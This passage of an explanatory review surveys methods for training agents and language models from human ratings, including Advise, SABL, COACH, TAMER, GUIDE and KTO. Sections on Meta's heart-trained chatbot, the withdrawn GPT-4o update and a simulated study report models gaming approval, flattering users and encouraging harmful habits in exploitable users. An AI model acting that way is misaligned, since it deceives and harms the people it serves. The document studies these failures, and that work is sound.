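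A single C also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally common. A lenient teacher might approve 95% of correct actions and 40% of incorrect ones. A "good" from this teacher should multiply the odds that the action is correct by only about 2.4, while a "bad" should divide them by 12. If half the actions are correct, the teacher's C is 0.775, and Advise will use a factor of 3.4 for both. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes corrections that use separate rates for wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting, though its judge is a computer model, not a person.

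REPaIR, a filter built by Kessler Faulkner and colleagues, estimates the reliability of marks separately for each action in each state. For each marked action, it stores the highest total reward the agent has earned in any attempt that included that action and that mark. It then rescales this total so that the lowest stored total becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The result is the trust score for a "good" mark, and 1 minus the result is the score for a "bad" mark. In simulations with policy shaping, REPaIR kept marks with a score of at least 0.35, reversed those at 0.05 or below, and discarded the rest.

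They tested REPaIR on a simulated task of placing six objects in two bins, where the teacher was right in a chosen share of the states and wrong in the others. They compared it with policy shaping at ten fixed values of C. When the teacher was right in 40% of the states, REPaIR did better than all ten. When the teacher was always right, it did better than six and worse than three. REPaIR therefore reduces the harm from a wrong guess about C, but it improved on learning with no teacher only when the teacher was right in at least 60% of the states.

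The Pac-Man state shows a weakness in the trust formula. If we treat the state's three values as totals for whole attempts (509 for left, 507 for the dead end and −501 for the ghost), the dead end scores 0.998 on the scale, so a "bad" for it has a trust of 0.002. REPaIR would reverse that mark and encourage the dead end, although the teacher was right. The filter catches praise for disasters but not for small inefficiencies, and it can give low trust to a teacher who is strict but right. This may partly explain why it sometimes did worse with perfect feedback.

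The results were less clear for a physical robot learning to grasp a cup. The "teacher" was a camera system that lost sight of the cup when the robot's arm got in the way, so its errors depended on the arm's position. REPaIR scored slightly higher than policy shaping with C set to 0.8 and much higher than policy shaping with C set to 0.2, but with five runs of each, the differences were not statistically significant.

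Some newer experiments also place errors where a person would plausibly make them. *COLLIE* (2026), which uses a few "neutral" or "bad" labels to steer what a simulated robot explores, remained robust when labels near the edges of unsafe areas were random. These errors are easier to tolerate than those of a teacher who is confidently wrong about a whole region, because random labels don't all push the learner in the same direction.

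A person's reliability can also depend on how the system asks for feedback. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people in virtual reality give feedback on how a robot moved around them. Unprompted feedback matched how safe people felt better than feedback the system prompted. A C estimated from one kind of feedback may therefore not hold for the other. Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed 20 studies on human-robot collaboration, and cite only two of them as having measured whether the feedback was correct.

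### Turning ratings into comparisons: GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE

Yamagata, Guo, Hosseini and their colleagues all used simulated teachers in their tests, with reliability fixed by construction. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that fewer than half of the methods for learning from preferences had been tested with people other than their designers. Pref-GUIDE, by Ji and Chen, was tested with people, but it handles their inconsistency without estimating C.

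It builds on *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), in which a person watches the agent and moves a mouse up and down a scale instead of pressing buttons. This produces a continuous stream of ratings between −1 and 1. The system shifts the ratings back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and adds them to the environment reward. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict the ratings so that it can supply them after the person leaves.

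Zhang, Ji and colleagues recruited 50 people who knew nothing about the algorithm or the three games, which were bowling, finding treasure in a maze and chasing an opponent in hide-and-seek. With ten minutes of feedback, GUIDE's success rate in the two search games was up to 30% higher than that of the same learner without human feedback. Adding ratings to the reward could have trapped agents in loops, as happened with earlier agents, but these games subtract 1 point for each step. Constant praise can at most offset that penalty, so an agent never scores more by wandering than by reaching the goal, which is worth 10 points.

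The network's task is harder than it looks because it depends on a person giving the same behaviour the same rating throughout. The scatter in Ji and Chen's plots of GUIDE's ratings is evidence against such consistency. For each game, they also took eight moments from one person's session and paired each with the most similar moment at least 100 time steps away. The paired moments looked almost identical but had very different ratings. However, they show these pairs for only one of the 50 people and do not report how large the differences usually were.

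Other recent studies found similar variation. The eight people in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* often gave different ratings to attempts with similar scores, although the behaviour in those attempts may have differed. In *GAINS*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), two operators watched the same videos of robot failures five times each, and more than half of the moments when they would have intervened differed by over a third of a second.

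Pref-GUIDE compares a person's ratings only with others from the same few seconds. Suppose someone rates exploring at 0.6 and standing still at 0.2 early in training. Later, with higher standards, they rate the same behaviors at −0.1 and −0.5. A network trained on the raw ratings learns that standing still early on scores higher than exploring later on, even though exploring scores higher within each period. Each window of ten ratings gives 45 such comparisons, which the system uses to train a new model of what the person wants. This removes the effect of slow changes in a person's standards, but if the person misunderstands the game, the comparisons will be wrong in the same way as the ratings.

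To deal with mistaken or inattentive people, Ji and Chen also built a version that combines the evaluators' judgements. They train a separate model for each of the 50 people, then use every model to compare two stretches of behaviour. If 35 of the 50 models rate the first higher, the pair gets a label of 0.7. They then train a final model on these labels. Each person's model counts equally, so the method needs no environment reward to check people against, but it relies on most people being right.

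Ji and Chen tested both versions on the period after the person leaves, starting from agents that GUIDE had trained. They also looked separately at the 15 people who had scored highest on tests of skills such as mental rotation, whose agents had done best under GUIDE.

| Feedback used | Result compared with GUIDE |
|---|---|
| Comparisons from one person, top 15 people | Better in all three games |
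| Comparisons from one person, all 50 people | Slightly worse in the treasure game |
| Votes of all 50 models | Best of the methods in every game; better than an expert-designed reward in both search games |

The second row shows that comparing people only with themselves doesn't make up for poor feedback. Voting does, but its lead over GUIDE is partly due to having more feedback, since each GUIDE agent learned from one person's session and the voting model learned from 50 sessions.

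In a fairer test, Ji and Chen gave both methods all the data by training a single model on everyone's feedback. This model did better than voting at bowling but worse in the two search games, where they think people's conflicting standards hurt its performance. Voting keeps those standards apart by training a separate model on each person's feedback and combining only the models' outputs. Graded labels such as 0.7 also worked better than recording only which side had won, presumably because a 26–24 split is much weaker evidence than a 50–0 one.

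Giving more weight to the people with the highest test scores would probably have changed little, because their models sided with the majority about as often as those of the lowest scorers. The 15 people with the highest scores made up 30% of the group and cast 30% to 31% of the winning votes, while the 15 with the lowest scores cast 29% to 30%. Weights based on each person's own record, like those of Yamagata and colleagues, might help more, but Ji and Chen did not try them.

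## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the training of language models

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Here the answer is the action, the conversation so far is the state, and the user is the teacher. The learner is a language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy is the probability it gives to each possible answer.

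Users do not rate most answers. Users of Meta's chatbot could press and hold a message to add a heart, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages received one. By comparison, COBOT's users had given feedback on about 5% of its actions.

The similarity to critique-based interactive learning doesn't extend to the training loop. Companies usually collect ratings first and train on them later, so users don't see the effect of their ratings and can't correct a misreading. The ratings also come from a huge number of people, and someone who rates two or three answers gives far too few ratings to estimate how reliable that person is.

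There is also no single target policy. One user wants a detailed explanation and another wants a short answer, so a mark can be right for the person who gave it and wrong for the next person with the same question. Advise is based on counting the marks for one action in one state, but such counts are of little use here because the same conversation almost never occurs twice.

### Who rates and who stays silent

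Unhappy users often rate answers more frequently than happy ones. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system in which ratings suggested a quality of 34%, while a corrected estimate put it at 83%. Honest ratings can produce such a gap. If 83% of answers are good, and people who get a bad answer are about nine and a half times as likely to leave a rating as people who get a good one, 34% of the ratings will be positive.

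Morandi and Viswanathan then simulated sparse ratings on a public set of answers, treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction reduced the error to 4 to 13 points, but only when they supplied rough figures for how often users press each button. Without those figures, the error was 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response rates fit the same ratings equally well. A similar ambiguity arises in I-SABL when a teacher gives too few explicit marks.

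Heart reactions are biased in a different way. Han and colleagues found them concentrated in emotional conversations, requests for recommendations and personal writing, and often at the end of a chat. A company that trains on hearts therefore gets feedback mostly from the kinds of people who give them, in the moods that lead them to do so.

Han and colleagues labelled a message 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not, which treated the lack of a heart on the other 99.9% of messages as disapproval. Appropriate refusals scored badly as a result, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety score to offset the problem.

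### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Developers have usually trained language models on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers labeled "desirable" or "undesirable". The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and feel losses more strongly.

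Training adjusts the model to lower the following loss, averaged over all the labelled answers:

loss = λ − v

after a thumbs-up: v = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀))

after a thumbs-down: v = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r))

The terms are:

- r is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under a reference model, usually a copy from before this training. It starts at 0 and rises as the answer becomes more likely.
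- z₀ is the reference point, which measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. In practice, Ethayarajh and colleagues pair prompts with answers to other prompts, average r over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with 0.
- σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number u into a value between 0 and 1.
- β controls how quickly v levels off as r moves away from z₀. A typical value is 0.1.
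- λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable answers, both 1 by default. The λ in the first line is whichever of the two applies, and only keeps the loss from falling below zero.

The reference point discourages changes that ignore the prompt. If training makes a cheerful sign-off more likely after every prompt, r rises for the answers people liked, but it also rises for the mismatched pairs, so z₀ goes up too and the loss hardly falls. To lower the loss substantially, training has to make a liked answer more likely specifically after its own prompt.

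For example, suppose a user gave a thumbs-up to an answer of 300 tokens, and training has since made each token about 4% more likely. Then r is about 12 for the whole answer. If z₀ is 2 and β is 0.1, then β × (r − z₀) is 1, v is 0.73 and the loss is 0.27. If the user had given a thumbs-down instead, v would be 0.27 and the loss 0.73, and training would lower the answer's probability again.

The two weights compensate for an imbalance between thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. In one experiment, they discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers and adjusted the weights, and KTO still outperformed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method that learns from comparisons. In another, they trained a model with KTO on only one answer per prompt, which cut the data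 by 72%. GPT-4 rated the model's answers above those in the dataset 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

These are good results for a method that gets less information per answer. But Ethayarajh and colleagues made most of their labels by splitting comparisons, labeling the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. They did not use button ratings from a chat product, which have the gaps and biases described above.

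Other researchers have since adapted KTO. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) applies it to image generators, *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to diffusion language models, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual. *SLIME* (2026) proposes a different method but credits KTO with matching or beating DPO and handling extreme imbalance.

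### Noisy and contradictory labels under KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO copes well with bad labels because the logistic function flattens at both ends. For β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, the table gives the loss after a thumbs-up and how strongly the label pushes r upwards.

| r − z₀ | Loss | Push, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.998 | 1% |
| −10 | 0.73 | 79% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
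| +10 | 0.27 | 79% |
| +60 | 0.002 | 1% |

In the top row, someone has approved of an answer that training has made far less likely. KTO practically ignores that label, which helps if the person pressed the wrong button. But Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that KTO can underfit because it also ignores correct labels on answers that are hard to learn. They expect DPO to do better when comparisons contain little noise and few contradictions.

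The protection is also missing at the start of training, when r is 0 for every answer and mistaken labels have their full effect on the model. Their effect shrinks only after other labels have moved the model the opposite way. If most people make the same mistake, the correct labels lose influence instead.

KTO handles contradictory ratings of the same answer much like the net label count in Advise. When both kinds of rating are weighted equally, a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down on the same answer have equal and opposite effects on training, so they cancel.

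A model trained with DPO can still favour the answer that only a minority of people prefer if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and β is 0.1, DPO's ideal result multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A reference model that was 100 times as likely to produce B as A would therefore still be more likely to produce B after training. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update moves the odds towards A, but this does not guarantee that A becomes more likely than B.

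Their proof assumes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have equal weight. If thumbs-up ratings have a weight (λ_D) of 10 and thumbs-down ratings a weight (λ_U) of 1, one thumbs-up outweighs nine thumbs-down on the same answer. They also note that following the majority conflicts with many ideas of fairness, since a minority with different needs gets a model trained to suit the majority.

### Training on hearts at Meta

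Han and colleagues used a method closer to TAMER than to KTO. They trained a reward model, a network that predicts how people will respond to an answer, on a million examples from Meta's chatbot. They resampled the data so that messages with hearts made up 10% of the examples. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts.

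They then trained three versions of a language model that differed in how much the predicted hearts counted alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
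| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280. The model received more hearts largely because it became more cheerful. It also learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

People often send a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The heart may have been thanks for the whole conversation, but it was recorded as a rating of the last message. The model learned to get approval without doing more of what people wanted, as did the agents that paced back and forth to collect praise.

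*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta project, which used ratings more cautiously to improve chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues tried models of several user responses, including hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. Trained annotators supplied the main reward. The team used predictions of a thumbs-up, and of whether the user would continue the conversation, only to select answers for the model to imitate. Nie and colleagues call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

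Feedback that people write in the conversation itself is not an easy substitute for ratings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on it improved scores on one conversation benchmark but not on a harder one.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. It later published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

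The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably increased the sycophancy further. The company called this an early assessment and did not report testing each change alone, so the ratings are a likely contributor but not an established sole cause.

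OpenAI's automated tests before the release looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive response from users.

Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings will make the model flatter them more, and a trial that counts the same ratings will show this as an improvement. The only warning in the review came from the expert testers, whose impressions did not depend on users' ratings.

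OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release even when its metrics were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider trials with volunteers before some releases, and explain updates more fully. It planned to keep learning from feedback, with more emphasis on long-term satisfaction.

### Leanings that many raters share

Collecting more ratings corrects some rating errors and entrenches others. Suppose a user has made a factual mistake, and raters choose between an answer that corrects it and one that agrees with it. In the first group, each rater picks the correction 60% of the time and errs independently. Raters in the second group slightly prefer agreement, so each picks the correction only 45% of the time. The table gives the chance that a majority of each group picks the correction.

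| Number of raters | 60% pick the correction | 45% pick the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The majority of a thousand raters is almost certainly right if each rater leans towards the right answer, and almost certainly wrong if each leans towards the wrong one. Checking whether raters agree doesn't distinguish the two cases, because people with the same leaning agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about paid raters, whose shared working conditions may shift their judgements in the same direction.

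*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the problem mathematically for comparisons between answers. It shows that if people lean strongly enough towards agreement, a reward model fitted to their choices will score agreement higher, even with unlimited data and therefore no random error. Training then magnifies the leaning. In the standard theory, it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(k × reward), where k is the strength of the training, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

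Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns one unit more reward than every correction. With the same rater preference, the model will agree 40% of the time at k = 1 and 83% of the time at k = 3.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they compared 64 answers that agreed with the user with 64 answers that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

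They suspect that the leaning is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, as with thumbs buttons, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. They have not tested this, but if it is true, ratings from users would be riskier than ratings from independent annotators.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated classifier on more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

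The share was also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, a harm that people can mark down only if they notice it. The share was well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements against their own values, and these conversations often included signs of regret.

Sharma and colleagues could not observe how the same users would have rated a better answer, and users who rate answers are not typical users. They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers by its scores had little effect on how common risky answers were, so a bias in users' ratings need not carry over in full to a model trained with other signals.

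### When only a few users reward bad answers

A tendency in how people rate answers can affect training even if very few people have it, as long as the model can identify them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had another language model play the users and rate its answers. They then trained the first model with KTO on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process with the updated model.

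In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits they wanted to indulge. Williams and colleagues made some users exploitable, meaning they would approve of answers encouraging the habit. The rest preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with background on the user, which gave the model clues about which kind of user it was talking to.

When only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It did so even when the background did not describe the exploitable users as gullible. Counting all the ratings would not reveal the problem, because both groups gave the model a thumbs-up.

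The study involved no real users, so it can't show how often they would reward such treatment in their ratings. Williams and colleagues think it plausible that a small minority would.

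## One feedback record under each method, and which errors each survives

Two methods can receive the same feedback and favour different actions. Suppose an agent has been in one state eight times and can choose between actions A, B and C. (Action C has nothing to do with consistency, which shares its letter.) The teacher responded as follows:

| Action | Times taken | "Good" | "Bad" | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
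| A | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next table shows each method's result for this record. The first two rows give average marks on a scale from −1 to +1, using the calculations from the two numerical agents that Loftin and colleagues built to represent TAMER and COBOT. The other rows give the probability that each action is the correct one.

| Method | A | B | C |
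|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark, ignoring silence | 0.33 | −1 | 0 |
| Average mark, counting silence as zero | 0.2 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Advise, consistency 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| SABL, reward-focused teacher | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| SABL, punishment-focused teacher | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Advise uses only the net label counts, which are +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. At a consistency of 0.8, these counts give weights of 4, 0.25 and 1, and dividing each weight by their total gives the probabilities in the table.

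The SABL rows use an error rate of 0.2, so each explicit mark has the same effect as in Advise, and only the silences make the results differ. If the teacher is reward-focused (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9), a silence has probability 0.26 after a correct action and 0.74 after an incorrect one, so it divides the odds by about 2.8. Two silences cut A's weight from 4 to 0.49, below C's weight of 1, which is unchanged because C was never tried. If the teacher is punishment-focused, the same two silences raise A's weight to 32. Silences also put B ahead of C in this case, although B's only explicit mark was a "bad".

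From this record alone, I-SABL would choose A and infer that silence carries no information. The teacher gave two marks of each kind and stayed silent twice after A and twice after B. Once I-SABL treats A as correct, the evidence that the teacher ignores mistakes exactly balances the evidence that the teacher ignores successes.

COACH has no row because the counts alone don't determine its result. Each update also depends on how likely the agent was to take the action at the time. Suppose the three actions start out equally likely, and the agent uses a softmax with a learning rate of 1 and keeps no trace. If the marks arrive as "good" for A, "good" for A, "bad" for B and "bad" for A, the agent ends up taking A 84% of the time. If the "bad" for A comes first, followed by the "bad" for B and the two "good" marks, it ends up taking A 65% of the time. In the first order, the agent was already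 taking A most of the time when the "bad" for A arrived, so that mark changed little.

### The four design choices side by side

| System | What a mark refers to | Silence | Teacher's errors | Environment reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBOT | Reward for the latest action, partly passed back to earlier ones | Zero reward | Averages them out, separately for each user | None |
| TAMER | A value to predict, shared among recent actions | No update | Averages them out | None; later versions add it with a hand-set weight |
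| Advise | A right-or-wrong label on the latest action | No evidence | One rate, set in advance | Multiplies the two policies |
| SABL and I-SABL | A right-or-wrong label; only the last mark on each action counts | Evidence, depending on the teacher's strategy | One rate, set in advance | None |
| COACH | A comparison with the agent's current behaviour, applied after a fixed delay | No update | No explicit model | None |
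| KTO | A label on a whole answer | Leaves unrated answers out | Gives less weight to labels that conflict strongly with the model | None |

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a recent survey, classifies some of these systems mainly by the last column. It puts TAMER under "reward replacement" because predicted marks replace the task's own score. It puts Advise and COACH under "reward-adjacent adaptive guidance", in which the reward is unchanged and the feedback acts on the policy or its gradient. The survey's table does not include COBOT or SABL.

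The classification helps determine which mathematical guarantees apply. The best-known proofs that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged cover rewards added to a task's score, so they don't directly apply to any of these systems. Bahrpeyma reports a local convergence result for COACH but only experimental support for TAMER and Advise.

The survey's classification is much less useful for predicting how a system will fail. Advise and COACH share a class, but a "good" and a later "bad" cancel out in Advise, while both can be accurate in COACH. The survey also labels TAMER, Advise and COACH as driven by feedback that depends on the learner's current policy. People may teach that way, but TAMER and Advise assume that feedback doesn't depend on the policy. Bahrpeyma finds no method in the reviewed set that adds a person's live feedback to the task's score, although GUIDE and the reward-shaping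 baseline that Griffith and colleagues tested both do this.

The older survey by Zhang and colleagues sorts methods by whether they treat a mark as a label on the policy, a reward, or an advantage. This grouping is a better guide to failure, because most of the failures below begin when a method treats a mark as something other than what the teacher meant.

### Independent slips

In the mildest kind of inconsistency, a teacher sometimes presses the wrong button, with the same probability each time and independently of other mistakes. Advise and SABL assume this kind of error and recover from it with enough marks.

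COACH also tolerates random errors, although it has no model of them. If a teacher reverses 20% of marks at random, the average mark for each action keeps its sign but shrinks to 60% of its former size, so the agent learns in the same direction but more slowly.

An agent that averages marks and always takes the highest-scoring action can fail after one mistaken mark. Suppose B is the correct action in the record above, and its one "bad" was a mistake. If the agent ignores silence, B's average is −1. A's average will always stay above −1 because A already has two "good" marks, so the agent will never try B again, however often the teacher marks A as "bad". In Advise, each "bad" keeps lowering A's count, and B is level with the others once A and C have also fallen to −1.

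This may partly explain why SABL learned the whole rat task in 53% of sessions and the averaging agent in 17%. TAMER itself is less exposed, because it moves its prediction only part of the way towards each new mark.

Simulated teachers often make only independent errors, so tests with them overstate how well methods designed for such errors work. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a study of robots that learn from comparisons, tests a teacher that reverses its answer at random 10% or 15% of the time, and contrasts it with one that errs mainly when the two options are close. The first teacher is as likely to get an easy comparison wrong as a hard one. A person is more likely to resemble the second, whose errors do less harm because a wrong choice matters least when the options are close.

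### The same mistake, repeated

People often repeat a misjudgement, so the assumption that errors are independent is only an approximation, as Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge, and it can be a very poor one.

Take a teacher who wrongly believes that a dead end is a short cut and marks the move "good" ten times. With the consistency that Cederborg and colleagues assumed, 0.7, Advise reasons as follows:

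ten "good" marks if the move is correct: 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

ten "good" marks if the move is incorrect: 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000059

likelihood ratio: (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800

Starting from even odds, the agent is now 4,800 to 1 in favour of a wrong move, or 99.98% sure of it.

Now suppose the teacher judges the move once, correctly with probability 0.7, and gives the same verdict every time. Ten "good" marks then have probability 0.7 if the move is correct and 0.3 if it is not. The odds that it is correct should be 2.3 to 1, a probability of 70%, which is the same as after one mark because the other nine add no evidence.

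A teacher with independent errors and a consistency of 0.7 would have less than a 3% chance of marking a correct action "good" ten times in a row. The unbroken run therefore suggests that the errors are not independent or that the teacher is more reliable than the agent assumes. Neither Advise nor SABL checks for this, and a teacher with a fixed opinion would produce the same run whether that opinion was right or wrong.

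The damage depends on the version of Advise. If the agent assumes that only one action is correct, the dead end has 4,800 times the weight of each unmarked action. In the version Cederborg and colleagues used, praise can at most double an action's weight, but ten mistaken "bad" marks on a correct action cut its weight to about 1/2,400 of an unmarked action's.

The agent can still recover by learning from the score. With that experiment's exploration settings, its own experience outweighs those ten "bad" marks once the correct action's learned Q-value is about 12 points higher than the alternative's. But the agent has to try the action to learn its value, and at first it does so about once for every 2,400 times it takes an unmarked alternative.

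No other method avoids the mistake from the marks alone. TAMER predicts praise for the dead end, and COACH makes the move more likely. The methods differ in how easily a teacher who notices the mistake can undo it. If TAMER's prediction has reached +1 and each new mark corrects 10% of the prediction error, seven "bad" marks bring it below zero, whether they follow ten mistaken marks or a hundred. Advise needs 11 "bad" marks after ten mistaken ones and 101 after a hundred.

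Recent work on other kinds of feedback suggests the same. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates teachers whose errors depend on features of the behaviour they judge. It finds that an error filter designed for uniform noise can have more trouble detecting these errors because they are correlated with the features. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* describes mistaken approvals as particularly harmful because they reinforce failed attempts, whereas mistaken rejections mainly slow learning. If the judge is a fixed program, it will probably approve the same kind of failure again.

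### What it costs to guard against repeated mistakes

The simplest protection is to give older marks less weight. Each time a mark arrives, the agent could multiply the existing count by 0.8 before adding the new one. Ten mistaken "good" marks would then give a count of about 4.5 instead of 10, and odds of 44 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1. Three "bad" marks would reverse those odds.

Fading also makes the agent forget correct marks. If the teacher's errors are independent, an ordinary count becomes more reliable as marks accumulate. At a consistency of 0.7, the fading count would still be wrong about one time in ten, however long the teaching went on. Faster fading makes this worse. If the count halves before each new mark, the latest mark always decides the outcome, so the agent follows every mistaken mark.

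An agent can also rely less on the teacher as it gains experience. Bahrpeyma describes PIES, a method by Behboudian and colleagues that applies advice when the agent chooses an action and gradually lowers the advice's weight to zero. Under the method's conditions, the agent reaches an optimal policy even if the advice was misleading. This approach requires a score that captures what the teacher wants, and it discards good teaching along with bad. The timing is also hard to get right. On the large Frogger board, the three methods compared with Advise faded the marks too early. REPaIR is more selective, but it can rate a teacher as unreliable when the teacher is right about a small inefficiency.

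More teachers help if they do not share the misconception and the system counts each person's verdict on an action only once. If the system pools every mark instead, one person who makes the same mistake ten times outvotes nine people who each mark the action correctly once. However, counting each person once discards useful information when a person's errors are independent from one mark to the next.

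A designer who knows why the teacher is wrong can model the cause. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the learner keeps track of what the teacher can see, and interprets critique as a comment on the situation as the teacher sees it. If a person praises a robot for reaching towards an obstacle that the person can't see, the learner treats the praise as a sensible judgement from incomplete information.

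*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It trains a model to fit its answers to a written description of the evaluator, then substitutes a description of an ideal evaluator when the model is used. This is meant to tie errors such as a taste for flattery to the flawed evaluator, so that they no longer affect the answers when the description changes. Both approaches require someone to identify the error first.

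### A misread silence

Advise, TAMER and COACH do not learn from a teacher's silence, so they cannot make errors by misinterpreting it, but when silence carries information they need more time than methods that learn from it.

SABL is the most vulnerable because its estimates depend on what it assumes about the teacher. With this record, A has a 0.91 probability of being correct if the teacher is punishment-focused. An agent that wrongly assumes a reward-focused teacher puts that probability at 0.32 and switches to an action it has never tried.

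Averaging has a different problem. Counting silence as zero lowers the score of an action the teacher likes once the praise stops, and Loftin and colleagues point out that giving silence a positive value would not fully solve this. Suppose each silence is worth +0.5. A correct action with one "good" starts at an average of 1 and falls towards 0.5 as the teacher, satisfied, stays silent. An incorrect action that once received a mistaken "good" still has an average of 1, so the agent eventually switches to it. SABL, with the right assumption about the teacher, would become more confident in the correct action with every silence.

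I-SABL is the best of these methods when the teacher's habits are unknown but steady. Loftin and colleagues also simulated tasks like the rat task with an error rate of 0.2, well above the rate they measured in people. I-SABL's advantage over an agent that ignored silence grew with the difference between the teacher's two silence rates, and I-SABL still compared well when the rates were equal. But it needs enough explicit marks to estimate those rates, and the record above has too few.

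None of these models accounts for a teacher who has stopped watching. With the reward-focused settings used for the record, two silences more than cancel one "good", so a teacher who leaves for a few minutes can undo their earlier feedback. A camera can detect whether the teacher is there, but not whether they are paying attention.

### Marks that shift with the agent's progress

The teacher may have meant all three marks on A. They may have praised A twice because it was better than B, then marked it "bad" when the agent seemed ready for something better. In that case C could be the action the teacher wants. Only the reward-focused version of SABL ranks C first, and it does so because of the silences.

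Of these methods, only COACH is designed for such a teacher. Advise and SABL treat the marks as contradictory, and TAMER can keep up only if it learns quickly.

The system of Yamagata and colleagues partly adapts to changes in a teacher's reliability. Each time it updates its estimate of the teacher's consistency, it reduces the weight of earlier evidence by 2%. However, it does not reduce the weight of older "good" and "bad" marks in its counts. A teacher who raises their standards will therefore look less reliable, while their outdated praise stays in the total.

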